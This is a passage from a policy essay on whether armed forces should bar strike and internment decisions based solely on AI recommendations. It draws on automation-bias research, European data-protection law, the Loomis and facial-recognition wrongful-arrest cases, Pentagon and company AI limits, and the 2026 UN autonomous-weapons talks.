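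Even the careful reviewer misses 60 civilians. Suppose a colleague then checks her list against separate evidence, such as reports from people who know the neighbourhood. If the colleague also catches 40% of the remaining mistakes and rejects 5% of the correct flags, the list falls to 848 names, of which 36 (4.2%) are civilians.

### How to improve review

Reviewers need enough time to find a mistake, but more time doesn't guarantee that they will look for one. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and that some studies found people relied less on automation when rushed. An army would probably gain more by giving officers a specific check to do in the extra minutes, such as finding out who owns a phone, than by giving them the time alone.

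It also helps to make checking easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that they can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A screen that shows "frequent contact with known fighters" may only make a wrong flag more convincing, while a link to the phone company's record of the owner would let the officer find the mistake.

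Another common proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. The research in *Trusting the Tool* supports this, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend time to deliberate first. Yet everyone in Holbrook's experiments had given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot contradicted them. Answering first may keep people from deferring to the machine only if they have good grounds for their answer. It does at least leave a record, so a supervisor can see when an officer changed her mind and ask why.

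This remedy has a further problem in targeting, where an officer often has a man's file only because the software flagged him. She knows this before she opens it. The army could mix in files on people the software had not flagged and hide which were which, but analysts would then have to look into the lives of people nobody suspects.

The effort of disagreeing matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for good work had no consistent effect, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. An army could ask for a short written reason for every approval, and not only for disagreement as ICE did, so that agreeing is no longer easier than disagreeing.

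Training probably helps, but what officers should learn is less clear. Experience protected the radiologists somewhat but made no visible difference among the bail judges. Since people review best when they are good at the task themselves, an officer may gain more from practice at telling fighters from civilians than from lessons on how AI works. She would also have to keep practising without the software.

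An army can find out whether any of this works by slipping files with known answers into its officers' queues. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of AI use in general have to count correct outputs that people leave alone as well as errors they catch. The army's test would have to do the same, or an officer could get full marks by rejecting every name. The test files would also have to include cases where the phone records themselves are misleading.

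## What has happened where decisions based solely on a machine are already forbidden?

For almost fifty years, civilian law has had some form of the rule that a machine's output may not be the sole basis for a decision. Banks, courts and police forces have all had to work under it, so there is some evidence of how people respond.

### From French courts to European police

France's 1978 law on data processing restricted the use of automated profiles of people in decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. Authorities and companies could not use such a profile as the *sole* basis for a decision. The rule for courts left out the word "sole", so a judge could not base a decision on a profile at all. Read literally, this rule comes close to the human-only position. But a judge who had seen a profile could still say that her decision rested on something else.

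The European Union adopted the weaker rule, first in a 1995 directive and then in article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards.

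The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers police and prosecutors. Its article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Here too a law can authorise an exception, as long as the person can at least get a human to intervene. A parliament could therefore allow detention decided solely by an algorithm without breaching article 11, though human rights law would probably stop it. In 2018 France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, passed the bill adapting the 1978 law to both EU measures, and France kept its stricter rule for courts.

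Hardly any of this applies to war. Both EU measures exclude activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, so they are very unlikely to cover strikes or internments by a member state's army abroad. The EU's AI Act of 2024 forbids police from making an adverse decision about someone based solely on a facial-recognition search of recorded images, but it exempts military uses of AI.

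### What "solely" came to mean

A bank can't escape article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm". European data protection regulators said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar approach to Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. A British statute passed in 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but also makes such decisions easier to justify.

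These tests cover the reviewer's powers, her skills and what she reads, but not whether she catches mistakes. A reviewer who had full authority and opened every file, but caught only 5 of 100 wrong flags, might well pass.

The EU's Court of Justice approached the problem differently in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman the court calls OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

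In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The ruling still allowed credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions.

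Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling depended on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the ruling could have been different.

The same gap could arise in the case of the flagged man. The intelligence unit that scored him could say it only advises, and the commander could say he doesn't know how the software reached 90. Under the reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen*, the score would count as the decision if the army struck nearly everyone who scored above the threshold. An inspector could check this from the army's records, without guessing what any officer was thinking. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review was careless, but it would help the inspector decide which units to examine more closely.

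### A risk score that may not be "determinative"

American courts have no equivalent of article 22, but one drew up a similar rule for sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares an offender with a group of similar people and rates his risk from one to ten. All three were high. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

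Loomis appealed, partly because the developer kept its method secret and the scores described groups rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but it may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

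It is hard to say what this rule forbids. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, which would mean they made no difference. But scores are useful only if they sometimes change a sentence, and in those cases they would seem to be determinative. The rule could instead allow a score to decide the sentence only when the other evidence is almost evenly balanced, which is roughly the not-the-main-basis position. Even then, an appeal court has little evidence beyond the judge's word about what he would have done without the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, and quoted a dictionary to show the difference. Even with those definitions, a judge may find it hard to tell whether she is considering a score or relying on it.

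The court also said that judges may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison, but it allowed them to use a low score to keep out of prison someone who would otherwise go there. Supporters of the human-only position might make a similar exception for advice in a person's favour.

Finally, the court required every COMPAS report to carry a written warning to judges that the developer keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody has yet checked the program on Wisconsin's population. The warning must also mention that some studies have raised doubts about whether the program rates too many people from minorities as high-risk, and that the developer did not design it for sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but thought the court itself had not understood COMPAS well enough.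 Her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from the developer.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, expected a high score to still make prison more likely, whatever the warning said. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience a set of fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The court's warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Putting the warnings in plainer language, or adding that the program wasn't very accurate, made almost no difference.

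Only the strongest version, which added feedback, a reward for being right and striking graphic warnings, had a clear effect. Participants followed the advice less often, but they became more likely to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth. The warning made them more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail, not sentences. Wisconsin's judges have more experience, but they see the same warning in report after report and may stop noticing it.

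### Robert Williams and the rule that a match is only a lead

Facial-recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. Many American police forces have rules against arresting anyone solely because of a match. Under these rules, a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm before making an arrest.

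In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had returned hundreds of possible matches for a man in a surveillance video, and a trained examiner for the state of Michigan mistakenly picked Williams. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), she later testified that she had "loved" details such as the thickness of his lips. Her careful look at the photograph was not an independent check, because the software had already selected Williams for looking like the thief.

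A witness faces the same difficulty if police put the person the software matched in a photo line-up. That person will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else there, so the witness is likely to choose them. The police then have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

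Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a match and a line-up without independent evidence. The city also agreed to train officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used the software to obtain a warrant. A court can enforce the settlement for four years. Indiana has since passed a law with a similar protection.

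The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes three by Detroit police between 2019 and 2023 and none since the settlement. That is encouraging, but three cases is a small number, and wrongful arrests can take years to become public. The most recent addition to the list, for example, is Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who was jailed in 2021 over a bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

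### Police who ignored the rule

The Washington Post asked police forces across the United States for records of arrests that followed a facial recognition match, and 23 had kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of these, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. The Post does not say what share of arrests this involved, and a force that keeps good records may be more careful than most. Police also credit the software with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, for which investigators gathered plenty of other evidence.

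Under police policy in St Louis, facial recognition matches "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". A detective there searched with a blurry picture of an attacker whose face was partly covered by a hood and a mask, and the software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Police then showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first put Gatlin's picture aside, but changed his mind after an officer encouraged him to think again. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The police had formally complied with the policy, because they had a witness as well as a match.

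A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. Police in Miami jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent cheque after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. But the bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a cheque of his own. Targeting software might correctly link a phone to a certain man while an analyst misunderstands what his calls mean.

One of the forces the Post named was in Florence, Kentucky, where officers had arrested people in four cases without independent evidence. At least one of those arrested admitted theft and so seems to have been guilty. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that officers had to be allowed to use common sense.

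In November 2026 a federal judge let another man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, sue a Florence detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank at the time. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. If other courts agree, a rule that police forces could ignore with little consequence would become a constitutional right that victims can sue over.

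In 2026, Yu and Wessler knew of 14 wrongful arrests, a list that does not include Osorio or Vernau. Other lawsuits are under way. Angela Lipps is suing for $10 million after US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). These cases show that the rule can fail badly even when it is clear and officers have plenty of time. Police arrested Gatlin eight months after the attack and had no urgent reason to skip the checks. We can't tell how often the rule fails, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests there have been or how many searches the police have made.

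More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police from using facial recognition at all, a civilian version of the human-only position. These bans prevent arrests like Gatlin's, but they also deprive police of leads that might have solved other crimes.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, for reasons that the experiments on automation bias illustrate. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person overseeing it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

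In the Loomis case, the court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk assessment tool on condition that they read a warning, even though nobody had checked the tool on Wisconsin's population. At ICE, a person also made every decision that involved the agency's risk assessment tool.

Green would keep humans involved, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public should then have a chance to reject it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who now usually have to show that a tool already in use does harm.

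His objection is stronger against a policy that tells an officer to use her judgement, because that policy relies on the ability he doubts. A rule that demands evidence from another source relies on it less, because a supervisor can look in the file and see whether anyone checked the suspect's alibi. It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. Without the rules, some agencies would probably have bought the software anyway, and their victims would have had no rule to cite. Even a weak rule can help someone who is able to go to court. Osorio's complaint, for example, relies partly on the Florence police's own policy, which treats a match as only a lead.

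### What carries over to war

Most of these mistakes were discovered because someone had a legal right to ask questions. Gatlin's public defender noticed a reference to facial recognition in a police report and investigated. In a later deposition, an officer mentioned that he had filmed the victim looking at the photographs. After watching the film, the judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the case. Even so, Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name. Many suspects never learn that police used the software on them, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

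A man killed in a strike has no lawyer and can't offer an alibi. No judge approves the strike beforehand, and his family may never find out that software had flagged him. If an army adopted the St Louis policy and regularly broke it, outsiders might never find out. Internment is closer to an arrest, but an internee may have no lawyer and may not see the evidence against him. The threat of a lawsuit, which led Detroit to change its rules, is also much weaker for an army fighting abroad.

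Almost the same problem arises in war as in line-ups. After software flags a house, an analyst may tell a drone crew that it belongs to a fighter and ask what they can see. If a man there is carrying a length of pipe, the crew is more likely to report a weapon than if they had known nothing about him. Their report would look like independent evidence, even though the flag had influenced it. The army could reduce this risk by asking some observers to describe what they see without telling them who lives in the house or why they are watching it.

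Other civilian remedies depend on courts, but an army could reproduce parts of them internally. An inspector with access to its records could calculate how often officers depart from a score, as the German court did for banks, and search strike files for evidence that did not come from the software. The inspector would need to be independent of the commanders under review. Detroit police had their own supervisors throughout, yet in February 2023, three years after arresting Williams, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

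## What have states and armed forces promised so far?

States have written detailed rules for weapons that attack by themselves and general principles for all other military uses of AI. Usually, only the general principles cover software that recommends whom to strike or intern. The main public commitments on military AI contain no equivalent of the European rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing".

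### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. American diplomats have told the United Nations that "appropriate" is a flexible term, so the required level of judgement can differ between weapons. The scope of such rules is also disputed. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

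The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. This includes weapons with software that points out possible targets, so the directive covers some recommendations, such as those of a Patriot battery in manual mode. But it doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, and Maven, which runs on screens at a headquarters, is probably one of these. If an officer sends a guided missile to the house of a man with a score of 90, the missile meets the requirement because she chose the target. The directive does not address how much thought she gave to the score, or internment.

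In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version was public by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency that relays the Washington Post. The Post also noted that several provisions of the 2023 version resemble safeguards that American diplomats had just helped to remove from a UN text. That is a reason to expect a looser directive, though the Pentagon could still keep those provisions.

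Congress may put the same words into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement covers how people use a weapon, whereas the directive's best-known sentence covers how engineers design one. Systems would also have to let operators step in, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records might have settled whether software selected the car that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died beside.

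The committee also wants reports of failures and near misses kept in one central place. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The provisions will become binding only if they remain in the final act that both houses pass and the president signs. Their effect on software like Maven would depend on which systems that act covers.

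The Pentagon is preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost. The command's autonomous weapons would come under whatever version of Directive 3000.09 is then in force.

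### The limits Anthropic and OpenAI set

Companies have tried to set limits through contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge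 in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

Anthropic's limit did not cover recommendations. The war against Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Claude reportedly helped Maven suggest and rank hundreds of targets. This was compatible with both of the company's conditions as long as people approved the strikes. The dispute was about a different use of AI, which neither side said was happening.

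OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's broke down. Its published terms allow all lawful uses, but its models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgement but not always human control, so this limit may exclude very little. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which would at least stop a later, looser directive from weakening the limit. It also argues that its models could not power an autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud, not on the weapons.

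The same clause bars the models from taking over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". That wording is broad enough to include internment, if the law or Pentagon policy requires a human to approve it. But a model could still recommend interning someone, and the officer responsible could approve the recommendation without looking for other evidence.

### How the Geneva text changed

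States have held most of their negotiations on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 discussing what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain.

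The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. To provide this, it said, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. States should also do what they could to prevent automation bias. The draft applied this last measure only to autonomous weapons, but extending it to targeting software in general would address the danger that officers approve whatever a program suggests.

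In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called for two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. An ordinary bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included the second rule, but states took it out. The rules would stop machines from attacking the flagged man on their own, but software could still recommend him to an officer as a target.

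On the last day of the experts' final session, in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pushed through many more deletions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that they removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That requirement was the closest the Geneva drafts came to a rule about machine recommendations. The diplomats also deleted a reference to ethics and requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, according to 谭's account of the same investigation. The changes were made in a closed meeting without cameras or outside observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

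The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting a few days later that the report still required control and human judgement, and included measures for exercising them. In the same session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

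Turkey gave an even narrower reading before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the text should not become the basis of a binding treaty. States could therefore all accept the text while disagreeing about whether it obliged them to change anything.

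### Whether the definition reaches advice

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that gives an officer a target's name and leaves the attack to her does not fit this description, though the boundary is less clear when the program is part of a network.

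Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The final version requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari thinks this could cover much more (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, an analytical program may classify it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. The program might then count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply targets to one, and states might have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. Sari isn't sure that the negotiators intended this.

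The definition also uses the word "capable", and the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a system that can fire by itself would seem to count even if its operators approve each shot. Targeting software that cannot fire a weapon would fall outside the definition, even if its operators approve everything it recommends.

Under the chair's explanation, the definition seems to exclude weapons that a commander sends against a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, provided that personnel determined the group themselves. Suppose software lists 40 men, an officer approves the list without reading it, and drones go to find them. If her approval counts as determining the group, careless approval of a machine's list would help to exclude the drones from the definition. If it doesn't, someone has to judge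 how much she contributed, and the definition gives no test for that.

### The review conference of November 2026

Campaigners hoped that the convention's review conference would use the September text to start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient foundation even after the deletions (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding treaty, and proposed to negotiate one within a year.

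Support for a new law on autonomous weapons was wide, though the counts differ. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states had been pushing for one. Stop Killer Robots gave a slightly lower number in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and the legal news service Jurist describes those 98 as either supporting a binding agreement or only being open to negotiating one.

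The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Delegates instead told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, blames Russia for the failure. Jurist also blames the United States because it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Russia and the United States had publicly taken much the same side since at least September, so it probably matters little which of them objected last.

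Accounts of the result also differ. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, presents it as opening the way to a pact, and the Swiss government called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than discussion by requiring the group to produce an instrument, but the states that removed the safeguards in September can still veto its contents. The chair had already said in March that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

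China has taken a position between the two camps. In September its delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

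### General principles that cover advice

Other commitments apply to military AI in general, and so to software that only advises. The table gives their central wording.

| Commitment | Operative words | Covers recommendations to strike? | Covers detention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI principles (2020) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes, like any use of AI | Yes, like any use of AI |
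| NATO's AI strategy (2021) | "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Yes, like any use of AI | Yes, like any use of AI |
| British policy on weapons (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | No, only weapons that identify, select and attack | No |
| British principles for all defence AI (2022) | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | Yes, like any use of AI | Yes, like any use of AI |
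| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | "appropriate context-informed judgments" | Yes, and it names decision-support systems | Not by name, but its scope is wide enough |

None of these promises would clearly forbid an officer from ordering a strike because of a score alone. In the case of the teacher killed over his brother's phone, the commander gave his officers eight minutes for each name. He could say that this was an appropriate level of care, and the text sets no minimum that an investigator could hold against him. A requirement for evidence from another source would be much easier to check.

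The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains the most useful detail. Its supporters agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. This covers officers who review a machine's recommendations as well as those who operate weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding, China and Russia have not endorsed it, and experiments provide only modest evidence that a short course would help.

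Support for statements of this kind has weakened. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

The UN General Assembly has begun to address military AI separately from autonomous weapons. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. It also asks states for their views on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which include targeting advice and detention software, but it sets no rule for these areas. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A follow-up, resolution 80/58, led to informal exchanges in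 Geneva in June 2026, which had no mandate to negotiate rules. Campaigners have asked for much more. Article 36, for example, has called for an end to the use of AI to generate target recommendations.

Israel's statements address machine recommendations more directly than most of these documents because Israel made them in response to reports about Lavender. Its military says analysts must examine each target independently. If "independently" means using evidence from another source, this rule is stricter than anything in the table. But the public knows of the rule mainly from spokesmen, who were defending the army against its own officers' accounts, and outsiders can't hold the army to directives they haven't read.

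### Nuclear weapons

States have made their firmest promises about nuclear weapons, and some of these cover advice. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and assessments that reach a president, as well as to the launch. People must take part in that work, though computers may be used in it too. The Seoul document repeated the pledge. The first version of the Political Declaration also contained it, but the United States dropped it from the version that other states endorsed later in 2023.

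Other nuclear commitments cover only the final decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill would likewise forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. According to the Arms Control Association, it omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill eight days earlier. Under the committee's version, AI could therefore still recommend targets for a nuclear strike.

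## Should armed forces commit never to rest these decisions on a machine's recommendation alone?

States' existing promises would not clearly prevent a strike based on a score alone. The UN talks in November left open whether future rules on autonomous weapons will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). An army that wants a limit on machine recommendations soon will therefore have to adopt one itself. It could stop using software to propose targets, forbid decisions based mainly on a recommendation, or forbid only those based solely on one. An army could also decide that existing law is enough.

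### Four possible commitments

In their statement for Article 36, Guyot and Moyes call for a halt to AI-generated target recommendations until international rules exist. The best argument for a halt is that it doesn't depend on how well officers resist bad advice, since they would have no machine-generated list to approve in 20 seconds. A halt would also address harm that begins before any strike. Guyot and Moyes object that these systems may encourage mass surveillance and label people for the purposes of violence, and they want individuals to have a right to keep their personal data out of them. It is hard to see how that right would work in a war, because fighters would be the first to use it.

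The harm a halt would do depends on how much software it covers. Guyot and Moyes are concerned with systems that "generate, identify or recommend targets", which could include a program that marks rocket launchers in satellite pictures. An army without that program would find fewer launchers, and some of those it missed would fire on towns. The proposed halt does not cover detention.

Guyot and Moyes want the eventual rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life and death decisions. This limit is attractive because it rules out strikes where a machine's flag has only token support, such as a neighbour's vague remark. But if an army applied it strictly, it would also rule out many strikes with much better support. In the invented territory described earlier, for example, observers checked everyone a program had flagged, and 89% of the people they confirmed were fighters.

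Most of the evidence still came from the machine. It was 90 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian (90% against 1%), whereas the observers were only nine times as likely to confirm a fighter as a civilian (90% against 10%). If the observers had made the same report about someone picked at random, the chance that he was a fighter would have been only about 8%. Where fighters are rare, other evidence would have to be very strong, such as the sight of a man carrying a rocket launcher, to count as the main basis for a decision. Some people would welcome such a strict requirement, since 11% of the people flagged by the machine and confirmed by the observers are civilians.

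Deeks's rule, that a decision should never rest entirely on a machine's recommendation, would let the army combine the flag with the observers' report. An inspector can check the file for other evidence without working out which reason mattered most to the officer. But the neighbour's remark might be enough to satisfy the rule. The army would also miss some real targets, such as the 900 flagged fighters whom the observers failed to confirm.

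An army could also decline to make a new commitment. Wavell Room, a British military website, points out that the law already obliges commanders to base their decisions on information from all available sources. A further rule might add little and be too rigid for emergencies. It would also be odd to forbid officers to act on software alone without settling whether they may act on the word of a single informer with a grudge.

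If armed forces rely on existing law, somebody still has to work out how much checking is feasible, often in a hurry. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who must answer for recommendations he can't fully audit "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". It adds that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard. Deeks's rule is the most practical starting point for an army that means to keep using targeting software, because it forbids the worst case and doesn't restrict most uses.

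### Deeks's case for a public commitment

Deeks states her rule in a single sentence. She argues at much greater length that the military should publish the laws, policies and principles that govern its use of algorithms, while keeping the algorithms and particular operations secret. She calls this "strategic transparency". Her main example of the lack of such transparency is American policy after the September 2001 attacks, when the United States held prisoners at secret sites and transferred others to countries that sometimes treated them harshly. Once these programmes became public, allies cooperated less and the country's reputation suffered.

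She expects openness to improve decisions, because other government departments, allies and academic computer scientists could point out problems early. She also thinks the public, Congress and allied governments would be more willing to accept tools whose purpose and limits the military had explained. By stating its rules, the United States could also encourage other countries to state theirs, and so influence how the law develops, as it has tried to do for cyber operations.

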